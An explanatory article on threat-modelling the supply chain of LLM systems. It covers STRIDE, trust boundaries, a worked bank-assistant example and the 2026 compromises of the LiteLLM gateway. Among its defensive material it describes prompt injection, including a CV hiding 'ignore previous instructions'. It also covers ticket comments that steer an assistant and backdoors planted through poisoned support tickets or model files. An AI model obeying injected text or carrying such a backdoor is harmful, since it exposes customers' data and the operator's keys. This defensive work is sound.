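# Supply-chain threat modelling for LLM systems: components, providers and trust boundaries

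## What a threat model is and what an LLM system is built from

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, which produces a file of numbers called weights. A computer uses the weights to calculate which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next. An LLM system is the product a company builds around those weights, such as a customer assistant or an agent that files expense claims. Most companies make only a small share of such a system themselves. They download weights that another firm trained, install code libraries that volunteers maintain, rent servers, and often send their customers' questions to a provider that runs the model for them. These outside parts and their makers form the system's supply chain, and any of them can be the source of a fault, an attack or an outage.

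Engineers use threat modelling to look for security and privacy problems in advance. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement by fifteen practitioners, defines the practice as analysing representations of a system "to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". The resulting threat model is a written account of what the system must protect, who or what could harm it, by what route, and what its owners do about each route.

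### Four questions and a drawing

Most threat modelling follows four questions: what the team is working on, what could go wrong, what to do about each problem, and whether the team has done the job well enough. Many people phrase the first as "What are we building?" Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, objects to that wording because it suggests that a team must analyse the whole product, including finished parts, when it can most easily change what it is working on now. His advice is hard to apply to supply chains, where the risky parts are mostly ones that nobody on the team is working on. A workable compromise is to include the point where a supplier's component enters the system. The team can't redesign a supplier's model, but it decides how to bring the model in and what the model may access.

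The second question is deliberately broad, so a provider's bankruptcy and a burglary both count as answers. For the third, Shostack lists four responses: reduce the risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. The Manifesto uses "good enough" in the last question, for teams that are just starting. Shostack prefers "a good job" because he wants teams to ask over the years whether they see fewer and milder problems.

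To answer the first question, teams usually draw a data-flow diagram. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* lists five elements: processes, which receive data and change or redirect it; data stores; external entities, which are outside the team's direct control, such as users and other companies' services; data flows between these; and trust boundaries. The diagram for a simple assistant might show a user, a web application, a store of company documents and a model, with arrows for the question, the retrieved passages, the assembled prompt and the answer. A model on the company's own server is a process, with its weights as a data store. A model that a provider runs is an external entity, and the team can't diagram its internals.

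A trust boundary is a place where data, code or control passes between parties or components that warrant different levels of trust. Engineers often mark it with a dashed red line. According to Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, calls across a boundary often need authentication and authorisation, and the receiving side may have to validate or reject the data. Microsoft's *Trust boundary* gives connections to third-party services as a standard example. An LLM supply chain has trust boundaries in at least six places: where code libraries, model files and training data come in, where prompts go out to a provider's model, where tools return results, and where a supplier passes data or access to its own suppliers.

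*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a healthcare case study, has eight boundaries, including the user, external resources, interaction with the LLM and model management. Its analysts treated every flow across a boundary as a possible attack path and assumed that flows inside one were secure. This limits the work, but the assumption fails for supply-chain attacks. A malicious library runs inside the application's zone with the application's rights, and it need not cross any boundary on a diagram of live traffic, because it already crossed one when someone installed it. A threat model of the supply chain therefore also has to show installations, downloads and updates as flows.

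### STRIDE

Many teams answer the second question with STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist named after the initials of six kinds of threat. The analyst goes through the diagram element by element and asks which of the six could happen there. Three of the examples below (spoofing, tampering and information disclosure) follow *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to LLM systems in use.

| Category | Meaning | Example in an LLM system |
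|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Making a false claim of identity | An attacker sends requests to a hosted model in the application's name |
| Tampering | Changing data without authority | An insider alters the documents that the model will draw on |
| Repudiation | Acting and then denying it | A tool's operator deletes a record, keeps no log and denies having done it |
| Information disclosure | Leaking data to people with no right to it | A user takes apart a phone app and finds the key to the model provider's service |
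| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | A flood of very long prompts uses up the application's quota |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | A stranger's e-mail gets the model to use a tool that the stranger may not use |

STRIDE has known gaps. Microsoft says it is no substitute for thinking like an attacker, and advises teams to challenge their security assumptions and consider what happens if those assumptions are wrong. Its examples include two assumptions about the supply chain, that open-source dependencies contain no malicious code and that cloud services are inherently trustworthy.

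Researchers have since built methods that include AI-specific threats, but these don't close the gap either. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three such methods to a company's business-intelligence system, which uses a hosted OpenAI model to help read customers' e-mails and write market reports. Their diagram of the system had 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. They compared the threats each method found with a list of ten LLM risks from OWASP, a community of security practitioners, and found that the methods gave limited support for supply-chain threats. The study covered one system at one company and analysed only the AI-assisted processes and the flows in and out of them, so it may have missed the routes by which the model and the libraries arrived.

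### The parts and who makes them

When a customer types a question, the application typically searches its own documents for relevant passages, combines them with the question and standing instructions, and sends the whole text to a model. The model may return a reply or a request to run a tool. If it requests a tool, the application adds the tool's result to the text and sends it to the model again. The table lists the parts involved in this process. Most of its product names come from *SoK* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study of software flaws across the LLM supply chain, and *Lifting the Veil on the Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

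| Part | What it is | Who usually makes or runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The text from which a model first learns | Model developers, who gather it from the web, books and code |
| Weights | The numbers that training produces | Model developers; sites such as Hugging Face distribute the public ones |
| Fine-tuning data and adapters | Further examples that specialise a model; an adapter is a small add-on file of weights | The system's owner, data contractors, or strangers who publish their work |
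| Tokenizer and chat template | The tokenizer cuts text into tokens; the template arranges instructions and conversation in the layout the model expects | Model developers, who ship both with the weights |
| Inference server | Software that loads the weights and computes answers | Open-source projects and chip makers (Ollama, Nvidia's Triton) |
| Gateway | Software between an application and several model providers, which holds the keys to them | Open-source projects and start-ups (LiteLLM) |
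| Retrieval store | A searchable collection of documents for the model to draw on | Database makers (Qdrant) supply the software; the owner and outside authors supply the contents |
| Tools | Programs the model can ask to act, for instance to search or send e-mail | The owner, software vendors and independent developers |
| Hosting | Servers, chips and networks | Cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud) |

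The small files in this list matter as much as the weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) includes malicious adapters, tokenizer manipulation and tampered weights among the weaknesses of the packaging stage.

The owner's largest choice is whether to call a hosted model, which a provider runs and customers reach over a network interface (API), or to run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. With a hosted model, the provider is responsible for the weights, tokenizer, template, inference server and chips. The customer has an access key and a contract, which may include a service-level agreement that sets measurable targets, and sees only the text it sends and receives. Huang and colleagues point out that customers of commercial models still need software to prepare prompts, filter answers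 and connect to other applications. Running an open-weight model adds components for fine-tuning, converting the weights between formats, compressing them and serving them, each with its own dependencies.

Neither open-weight nor hosted models are plainly safer. An open-weight model gives the system's owner more parts to vet, but it is a fixed file that keeps working if its maker closes down. A hosted model leaves fewer parts to inspect but concentrates the risk in one company, which receives the prompts and can withdraw the service. Many systems use both, and a company that runs open weights on a rented cloud server still has to trust a provider.

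### What 3,859 applications depend on

*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) examines how such parts combine in practice. It traces the 109,211 models, 2,474 datasets and 8,862 libraries behind 3,859 applications hosted on Hugging Face on 18 July 2025.

Only 2,975 of those models appear directly in an application. A crawler found the others by following fine-tuning links from these models to their ancestors and descendants. Of the models in direct use, 42.8% are themselves fine-tuned versions of other models, and the longest chain is 40 generations. Just 161 models account for 98,436 descendants, or 90.1% of the collection. This concentration is partly a result of the method, since the crawler started from models already in use and gathered their descendants. Even so, a flaw in any of the 161 could spread to at least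 a hundred other models.

Libraries also form deep dependency chains. Nearly half are seven levels deep, and the deepest has fifteen levels. The libraries have 1,229 publicly recorded vulnerabilities, 207 of them critical, and 49% of the applications depend on at least one affected library. Most of this is due to neglect, since a fixed version existed for all but 77 of the vulnerabilities, and about 70% of the affected applications could have reduced their risk by updating.

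Much less is recorded about models and datasets. Only 308 applications named the datasets behind them, and even after reading model descriptions with an LLM's help, Ma and colleagues could link only 68 datasets to a parent collection. They also searched user discussions for reports of problems and checked the hits by hand. Only 8.9% of the hits were real issues, which left 50 for applications, 325 for models and 18 for datasets. Most of the dataset issues were loading errors or poor data. Libraries have public vulnerability databases, and the researchers found nothing comparable for models or data, so these findings don't show that datasets are safer than libraries.

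The 49% figure also needs careful interpretation, because a recorded flaw in a library doesn't mean that an attacker can reach it through the application. Many of these applications are little-used demonstrations (2,498 had 50 likes or fewer), and the most popular model among them generates images, so a bank's production system may look quite different. The counts don't include hosted providers.

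Wang and colleagues studied 529 vulnerabilities reported between January 2023 and October 2024 in 75 prominent LLM projects. About half were in the application layer, which includes gateways and frameworks for chaining model calls, and 42.7% were in the layer that trains and serves models. Fixes existed for only 56.7%, and 8% of those fixes did not work. In the Hugging Face study, 94% of library flaws had a fix. The two samples differ, since Wang and colleagues drew heavily on a bug-bounty site, but the gap suggests that "keep everything updated" is weaker advice for young LLM software than for the older libraries it depends on.

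### Three differences from ordinary software

The libraries and servers in an LLM system are much like those in ordinary software, but nobody can read the model's weights for malice. A reviewer can find the line in a library's source code that copies passwords to a stranger's server. There is no such line in a weights file, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers acting together. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which cyber agencies of eight countries issued jointly in March 2026, warns that malicious changes to a model can be hard to detect before testing. One such change is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, so testing catches it only if the tester happens on the trigger. Checksums and signatures confirm only that a file is the one its publisher released,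 and a publisher can release a bad file. Compiled programs are also hard to read, but a customer can often rebuild one from source and compare the two. Rebuilding a large model would take the original training data and a great deal of computing power, and few customers have either.

Instructions and data also reach an LLM as the same text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can stop this for good with parameterised queries, which mark whatever arrives in a given slot as data. An LLM has no such slot, because it predicts the next token from all the text it is given. A job applicant's CV with the hidden words "ignore previous instructions" may therefore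 work as a command to the system that screens it. This is prompt injection, and David C wrote in December 2025 that it may never have a complete fix. Researchers can make it less likely to succeed by training models to give less weight to commands inside documents. He advises using ordinary, non-LLM controls to limit what the system can do, because he expects the model will sometimes follow instructions from the wrong party. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* likewise treats the assembly of the prompt as a security boundary. In a supply chain, anyone who supplies text to the model, even a tool's one-line description, may therefore be supplying instructions.

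A hosted component can change without the customer installing anything. A library on a company's server stays at its version until someone updates it, but a provider can replace a hosted model's weights, compress them to save money or add a filter while the customer's code and requests stay the same. NCSC New Zealand recommends keeping a registry of approved model versions and testing each new one before use, but a customer can do this only if it learns that there is a new version. Other online services also change behind their interfaces, but a program that relied on the old behaviour often fails with an error, whereas a changed model goes on returning fluent text. The same prompt can also produce different answers when nothing has changed, so one odd answer is weak evidence of a change, and the customer has to compare many answers from before and after.

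## A worked threat model of a bank's customer assistant

The bank in this example and all the figures about it are invented. The bank's app has an assistant that answers customers' questions about fees, cards and disputed payments, and opens a ticket for staff when a question needs a person. The assistant can't move money.

A customer's question goes to the application, which searches a store of the bank's policies and price lists, adds the relevant passages to the question and sends the text to a gateway. The gateway, open-source software similar to LiteLLM, forwards the text to a hosted model. If the provider doesn't respond, the gateway uses an open-weight model on the bank's servers instead. The bank downloaded this fallback model from a public site and trained an adapter for it on five years of support tickets. Either model can send the application requests to read or open tickets in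 a ticketing service that another company runs. Every night the application sends its logs, including conversations, to an analytics firm that reports on what customers ask about.

In a data-flow diagram, the application, the gateway and the fallback model are processes. The document store, the logs and the weight files are data stores. The customer, the model provider, the ticketing company and the analytics firm are external entities. Only bank staff can add documents to the store, so it is inside the bank's zone. If an insurer could upload leaflets, the bank would have to treat their text as warily as a tool's results. The table below also includes installations, downloads and training.

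| Boundary | What crosses it | What the bank takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Package | Releases of the gateway, the inference server and the libraries they depend on | The maintainers still control their accounts, and the registry delivers what they published |
| Model-file | The open-weight model's weights, tokenizer, chat template and settings | The publisher trained the model as described and hid nothing in the files |
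| Training-data | Old support tickets, partly in customers' own words | The tickets are honest, correct and free of private data |
| Provider | Prompts with customers' questions go out; answers come back | The provider runs the model it advertises, keeps the prompts private and stays in service |
| Tool | The ticketing tool's description and the text of tickets come in; requests to read or open tickets go out | The description is accurate, and the tickets contain no commands |
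| Sub-supplier | The analytics firm passes the logs on to its cloud host and its contractors | Companies the bank has never dealt with will protect the data |

### Threats and controls at each boundary

Every conversation passes through the gateway, which also holds the key to the hosted model. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can publish a release that works normally but also copies the key. In STRIDE terms, this is tampering followed by information disclosure. An attacker could also use spoofing, by registering a package under a name close to the real one. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a newer variant in which attackers register package names that language models have made up. A developer who copies an install command from a coding assistant may then download malware.

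At the package boundary, the bank installs only exact versions whose checksums it has recorded, and it waits a week before accepting any new release except an urgent security fix. Staff test the checksum check by putting an altered but harmless package into a test build and confirming that the build fails. A bad release from the real maintainer's account would still pass this check, so the only protection against it is the delay, which helps only if someone else finds the problem within the week.

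The open-weight model arrives as a folder of files, and an attacker can exploit more than the weights. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* describes a spoofing scenario in which a popular model called WizardLM disappears from a public site and an attacker uploads a malicious model under the same name. Some file formats can also run code as they load, which would give the attacker the model server's rights (elevation of privilege). An attacker could tamper more subtly by editing the chat template so that the model recommends a fraudster's phone number. MITRE points out that this kind of attack needs no software flaw, since the server processes the template as designed.

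For this reason the bank's model server loads files only from an internal store, where staff have recorded a checksum for every file, including the small ones. They test this by changing one character in a spare copy of the template and checking that the server refuses to load it. Passing this test doesn't rule out a backdoor that the publisher trained into the weights.

Customers wrote much of the text in the support tickets, although the tickets look like internal data. Someone who guesses that the bank will train on them could file dozens that repeat a false claim next to an unusual phrase. This is tampering, and *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024) calls it a "Water Table Attack" because it contaminates a source that later users depend on. If the bank hires a contractor to sort and label the tickets, the contractor's staff could do the same. The adapter may also memorise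 one customer's account number and repeat it to another, which is information disclosure. If the bank keeps no list of the tickets it used, whoever planted the false ones can deny it and nobody can trace them.

The bank's control is a filter that removes names and account numbers and admits at most five tickets per customer. To test it, staff add tickets with made-up account numbers before training, count how many of those numbers get through, and try to make the finished adapter repeat one. There is no equally good test for false claims, because the tester would have to guess which claim an attacker had planted.

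With the hosted model, the bank can check much less. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, warns that customers rely entirely on the provider's integrity and transparency, and that their own controls, however strong, don't protect them if someone tampers with the model upstream. The provider boundary is also exposed to other threats. A thief with the bank's key can send requests in its name (spoofing), and MITRE describes criminals who resell access to hijacked accounts. A flood of long questions can use up the bank's quota (denial of service). The provider may also start training on customers' prompts unless they opt out, a change of terms described in OWASP's 2025 entry, and this could lead to information disclosure.

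To guard against a stolen key, the bank has the provider accept the key only from the bank's network addresses and sets a daily spending limit. Staff check the address restriction by trying the key from a laptop outside the network. Neither measure affects what the provider does with the prompts or the model, so the bank also needs contract terms and a set of test questions that it puts to the live model every day.

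At the tool boundary, the threat comes from the text of the tickets. Anyone who can comment on a ticket can write that the assistant should look up all recent mortgage complaints and include them in its reply, and the model may obey this prompt injection. In the bank's first design, the assistant uses an administrator's key to the ticketing service, so a comment could let an ordinary customer see whatever an administrator can (elevation of privilege). The ticketing company's records would show only that "the assistant" read the tickets, so the person who caused it could deny responsibility (repudiation).

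The application should make this decision instead of the model. It attaches a short-lived key that opens only the signed-in customer's tickets, regardless of the model's output. To test this, a tester bypasses the model, signs in as one customer and requests another's ticket directly from the service, which must refuse. The test gives a clear pass or fail, which is rare with language models. OWASP's *3. Development-time threats* also advises storing such credentials in a secret manager, out of the agent's reach. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists the theft of credentials from an agent's configuration as a separate technique.

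The sub-supplier boundary is the one the bank can't observe at all. A contractor of the analytics firm falls for a phishing e-mail, and a thief copies the logs (information disclosure). Criminals then phone the bank's customers, pose as its staff and quote real conversations to them (spoofing). GCSCC (2026), a cyber-security centre at the University of Oxford, describes how such disruptions can cascade through connected companies well beyond where they began.

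The bank has no contract with the contractor and can't inspect its computers, but it decides what to send to the analytics firm. It can send counts and topic labels instead of the conversations. To check the change, an employee can use an unusual phrase in a test conversation and search the next night's export for it. The firm's reports become less useful, but someone who stole the logs wouldn't get the text of customers' conversations.

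### Ranking the threats

The bank can't fix everything at once, so it ranks the threats by what the affected component can reach. The three levels of reach, from highest to lowest, are keys that open other systems, many customers' data or answers, and a single customer's data or answers. The bank breaks ties by how hard the problem would be to notice, then by how fast it could undo the problem.

Putting reach first fits OWASP's 2026 guidance, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* summarises. Like David C, OWASP tells designers to limit what the model can do, but it also tells them to limit where the output can go. Reach is also the easiest of the three to establish, because staff can list the keys and permissions on each server.

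The table ranks one threat from each boundary, plus an ordinary outage, before the bank adds any controls. At this stage the gateway's server also holds the passwords to the document store and the ticketing service.

| Rank | Threat | Reach | Time to notice | Time to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A malicious gateway release copies keys | Keys to other systems | Perhaps months, since the assistant works as usual | A day to replace the keys; copied data is gone |
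| 2 | A contractor of the analytics firm loses the logs | Many customers' data | Perhaps never | Impossible |
| 3 | False tickets plant a backdoor in the adapter | Many customers' answers | Perhaps never | An hour to remove the adapter; weeks to clean the data and retrain |
| 4 | A ticket comment makes the model read other people's tickets | Many customers' data | Days, if someone reads the logs | Minutes to switch off the tool; leaked data is gone |
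| 5 | The provider replaces the model with a worse one | Many customers' answers | Days, through complaints | An hour to switch to the fallback; the old model may be gone |
| 6 | An altered chat template inserts a fraudster's phone number | Many customers' answers, while the fallback runs | Days, through complaints | An hour |
| 7 | The provider has an outage | Many customers' answers | Minutes | Minutes, if the fallback works |

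Changing a permission can change how the threats rank. Once the assistant has a key for only the signed-in customer's tickets, a hostile comment can expose one person's tickets at most, and the fourth threat drops to last place. If the bank moves the other passwords off the gateway's server, a thief would get much less, but the gateway would still rank first because it needs the model key to work.

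Ranking each threat separately hides how one can enable another. The outage ranks last, but it would switch customers to the fallback model and expose them to any tampering in the adapter or the template. An attacker who had planted a backdoor in the adapter could force the switch by exhausting the bank's quota. The bank should therefore test the fallback as thoroughly as the hosted model, even though no customer uses it on most days.

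### Where a likelihood score disagrees

Many companies rank risks by multiplying likelihood by impact. Suppose the provider has six outages a year and each costs the bank £20,000 in extra phone calls and staff time. The expected cost is £120,000 a year. A malicious gateway release would cost £5 million, and the security team puts the chance of one at 1% a year, so the expected cost is £50,000 a year. By this method the outages come first and the gateway second, while the bank's own ranking has the gateway first and the outages last.

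The ranking depends on the 1% estimate. At 5%, the expected cost of a malicious release is £250,000 and the gateway ranks first. The two threats tie at 2.4%, and nobody at the bank knows whether the true risk is above or below that. Three years of using the gateway without an incident wouldn't settle the question, because the chance of such a record is about 97% if the yearly risk is 1% and still about 86% if it is 5%.

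Attackers also choose their targets, and a library becomes more attractive to them as more companies install it. A lack of past incidents is therefore a poor guide to a library's future risk. Incident records also omit the most successful tampering, because nobody finds it.

Larger samples have similar problems. For its 2026 list of LLM risks, OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post by a security-software company. Practitioners voted prompt injection the greatest risk, but on incident counts alone it would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP gave the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter. It attributes the low count to teams that "fight injection hard", so that fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible,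 but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the threat. Even with a complete count, the bank could not estimate a likelihood without knowing how many systems had run without an incident.

Likelihood scores do work for outages, where the bank has its own records and past outages are a fair guide to future ones. Under its ranking by reach, the bank has little reason to fix a nuisance that recurs every other month. The bank should use expected cost for frequent, visible failures and the ranking for tampering and leaks. The ranking requires judgement too, but mostly about the bank's own servers, which staff can check.

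### Catalogues of threats

An analyst who starts with an empty table will miss things, and public catalogues help find them. The best known is the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which OWASP (2026) last revised in August 2026. Supply chain fell from third on the 2025 list to fourth. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* describes the new entry as covering third-party models, training data, adapters and other model files that attackers could poison, alter or replace.

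A bank that read only this entry would miss much of its own supply chain, because OWASP lists several of the threats above under other headings. It puts the false tickets under data and model poisoning (now fifth), the administrator's key under excessive agency (now third), and the exhausted quota under unbounded consumption (now sixth). In December 2025, OWASP also published a separate top ten for agents, which are systems in which the model acts through tools and keeps a memory between sessions.

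The superseded 2025 supply-chain entry is still useful for its detail. It has thirteen scenarios and ten controls, and it covers problems that need no attacker, such as unmaintained models and datasets whose licences forbid commercial use. It also warns that a publisher can fine-tune a model to do well on published safety tests, and recommends testing a model on the buyer's intended tasks.

The July 2026 release of MITRE's catalogue sorts attack techniques under 16 tactics, which are attackers' aims, such as gaining initial access or stealing data. One technique, "AI Supply Chain Compromise", has six sub-types, each rated by the evidence for it. Software, data, models and agent tools all have the top rating, "realized", which means that attackers have used the technique in a real incident. Container registries, which store packaged software ready to run, are rated "demonstrated", and hardware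 only "feasible". These ratings suit the bank better than made-up percentages, because often all that is known about an attack is whether it has happened yet.

Those four "realized" sub-types correspond to the bank's package, training-data, model-file and tool boundaries. None of the six fits a provider that replaces its own model or an analytics contractor who loses the logs.

FINOS fills part of that gap because it writes for financial firms that use hosted models. Its entry on tampering includes graphics chip firmware, operating systems, cloud software and machine-learning libraries in the model's supply chain. The bank can use the entry to ask the provider where the model came from, how the provider controls updates, and how the provider would detect tampering.

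*Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), from the US standards institute NIST, is more academic. The March 2025 edition classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and by the stage of the model's life at which they occur. Its exact terms are useful for distinguishing, for instance, poisoned training data from direct changes to the weights. It covers outages, contracts and suppliers' contractors in less depth because its subject is attacks on models.

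MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in 2025, is a method for modelling threats to systems of AI agents. The analyst divides the system into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the marketplace of agents around it, and looks for threats within each layer and attacks that cross between layers. This is more detailed than the bank needs for an assistant with a single ticketing tool, but it would be worth the effort if the assistant began to deal with other companies' agents.

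The catalogues are most useful after the team has drawn the boundaries. The bank ranked the gateway first because of the keys on its server, a detail that no catalogue contains.

### Harm without an intruder

Suppose a customer asks how long she has to dispute a card payment. The assistant tells her 120 days, but the limit is 60, and she loses her claim. Nobody posed as someone else, altered any data or exceeded their rights, so none of the six STRIDE categories fits. The cause may still lie in the supply chain, because the bank shortened the limit from 120 days two years ago and the adapter learned the old limit from tickets that predate the change.

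This gap is the main objection to using STRIDE for AI systems, and other security checklists share it. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) compared the ten risks on OWASP's 2025 list with the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard list of software flaws. They found close matches for supply-chain compromise, such as downloading code without checking its integrity. Only misinformation had no match, which they attributed to how models generate text.

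The gap matters because wrong answers are common. Misinformation ranked near the top in OWASP's incident data but near the bottom in the practitioner vote, the widest disagreement on the list. The combined score moved it from ninth place to seventh. Incident counts need the same caution as before, though here they may overstate the problem rather than understate it, because a wrong answer is easier to spot than a stolen key.

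One reply is to design the system as if the model might act maliciously, and to give it no access that the designers would withhold from an attacker, as nccdavid, writing for the security consultancy NCC Group, recommends. STRIDE then applies again, because a model that closes the wrong ticket through a misunderstanding does the same damage as a vandal, and the same limits on its key prevent both. This works well for tools but does little for the customer who missed her deadline, because answering her question was the assistant's job and required no special access.

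Another reply is to stretch the categories, but this only works for some events. An outage can count as denial of service even if nobody caused it deliberately. Calling it tampering when a provider replaces a model with a worse one doesn't work, because tampering is an unauthorised change and the contract may well authorise the replacement.

The better defence of STRIDE is that it is a checklist for security, and a threat model can cover more than security. Shostack's question about what could go wrong also covers plain error. The bank can keep STRIDE for intruders and also ask, for each part of the diagram, what happens if that part is wrong. For the dispute deadline, this leads to a rule that the assistant may state a fee or time limit only if the application finds the same figure in a current document. Staff can test the rule by asking both models about every term that changed in the past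 two years. The fallback model is more likely to fail, because of those old tickets.

### Estimating what the team missed

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues judged their three methods against the OWASP list, which is a coarse measure of completeness. A team could cover all ten entries and still not notice that customers' complaints end up in the training data.

The bank can roughly estimate how many threats it has missed by giving the same diagram to two teams working separately. Suppose the first team finds 20 threats, the second finds 18, and 12 are on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If it found the same share of all threats, its 18 are 60% of the total, which is therefore 30. Together the teams have found 26, so about four are missing. The overlap also measures consistency, and a much smaller one would mean that the result depends heavily on who does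 the work.

This method, which biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake, assumes that the teams search independently and that every threat is equally easy to find. Neither is quite true. Two teams from the same bank have probably taken the same courses and read the same catalogues, so they tend to overlook the same threats, and the real total is probably higher than 30.

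## LiteLLM in 2026: two compromised releases of a model gateway

The bank ranked a malicious gateway release as its worst threat, although nobody there could say whether the yearly risk was 1% or 5%. In 2026 attackers twice published malicious releases of LiteLLM, a gateway much like the bank's. They used stolen publishing passwords in March, and in October they took over the project's release system, which built and signed the malware.

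LiteLLM is an open-source Python library and server that lets an application call more than 100 models using one request format. A company of the same name maintains it. Wiz, a cloud-security company owned by Google, reports in *Three’s a Crowd* (2026) that LiteLLM is present in 36% of cloud environments.

### Why attackers want a gateway

*LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, explains that LiteLLM's server keeps all its provider keys in one database, so anyone who breaks into the server gets access to all the accounts at once. The attacker doesn't need to break into the model providers themselves, as Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* also points out.

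Criminals can easily use stolen keys for "LLMjacking", which means running models on someone else's account and leaving the victim with the bill. Some don't need malware to do this. In *Off Guard*, Shriki (2026) scanned roughly 3,000 publicly reachable LiteLLM servers and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no key. A malicious release also reaches companies that keep their gateways behind a firewall, because their own staff install it.

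### March: stolen publishing passwords

The March attack started when a criminal group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Datadog Security Labs traces the group's campaign from Trivy to the JavaScript package registry npm, then to the internal code store of Trivy's maker, then to the security company Checkmarx, and finally to PyPI, the main public registry for Python libraries. The attackers used credentials stolen from one target to break into later ones.

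LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build pipeline, the automated sequence that tests, scans, packages and publishes each release. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), attributes the compromise to three weaknesses. The pipeline didn't specify a fixed version of Trivy, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived passwords for publishing to PyPI and to the registries for Docker images (software packaged ready to run on a server). The malicious version of Trivy could therefore read these passwords, even though a scanner doesn't need them.

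On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's pipeline, and uploaded 1.82.8 soon afterwards. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware looked for cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for logging in to other servers and any secrets in the server's settings. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that contained LiteLLM's name but didn't belong to the project. The attackers didn't change the public source code, so a customer who reviewed it would not have found the malware.

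A mistake by the attackers exposed the malware. According to Trend Micro, it kept starting copies of itself until machines crashed. Without the crashes, the release might have stayed up much longer. One developer had Anthropic's model Claude examine a fresh download in an isolated container. Claude confirmed the malware and, Willison (2026) reports, suggested PyPI's security address. PyPI received 13 reports in all.

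Accounts differ on how long the compromised releases stayed up. LiteLLM gave "about 40 minutes", Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* gives about three hours, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is the most credible because PyPI carried out the quarantine and its download count fits that duration. Users downloaded the compromised releases more than 119,000 times, which over 2 hours 32 minutes is about 780 a minute, a little under half the usual rate of about 1,700 for all LiteLLM versions. If the releases had been up for only 40 minutes, the rate would have been almost 3,000 a minute, far above usual. PyPI infers that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest.

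Download counts are a poor measure of the number of victims, since a single build server may fetch the same package many times a day. The security firm CloudSEK's figure of 2,500 affected organisations is an estimate of possible exposure, and the number of confirmed thefts could be far smaller. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, writes that the releases "may have exposed" credentials from that many organisations.

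### Malware that runs whenever Python starts

In the March release 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the gateway's server file and ran only when a program loaded that file. Installing the other March release, 1.82.8, was enough to trigger its malicious code, even on a machine where no program used LiteLLM (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*).

This is possible because Python checks the folder of installed libraries for certain startup files each time it starts, and runs the instructions in them. Developers use these files to tell Python where to find code or to switch on monitoring. Any package can put one there during installation, and every Python program started in that environment afterwards runs it first.

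The October attackers did the same with version 1.107.0. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found three added files, two of which Python loads every time it starts. One triggered a program that stole much the same secrets as in March, plus browser passwords and the provider keys in LiteLLM's database. The other started a remote-control program. Every hour it looked up a server address in a file on GitHub, repeated the theft, and downloaded and ran whatever code the attackers had put on that server. Microsoft's analysis, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), also focuses on the startup files.

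A team that only searches its own code for LiteLLM will therefore miss some infected machines. It has to check what was installed on each machine, including dependencies of other libraries. Installing a clean version over the bad one isn't enough. The Korean post tells users to delete the malicious files, reinstall, and then replace every secret the machine could reach.

The remote-control program would also have bypassed the rule that the bank's key works only from the bank's own network addresses, because an attacker who runs code on the gateway's server is already at an approved address. The daily spending limit would still have applied.

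### October: the project's own pipeline

On 27 May someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file in a public code repository. It contained the master key to the company's installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for AI agents that propose code changes. Staff soon noticed and overwrote the file, though this could not remove any copies other people had already made. They also listed the exposed keys for revocation. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), the company's account of the cause, reports that they never revoked the master key.

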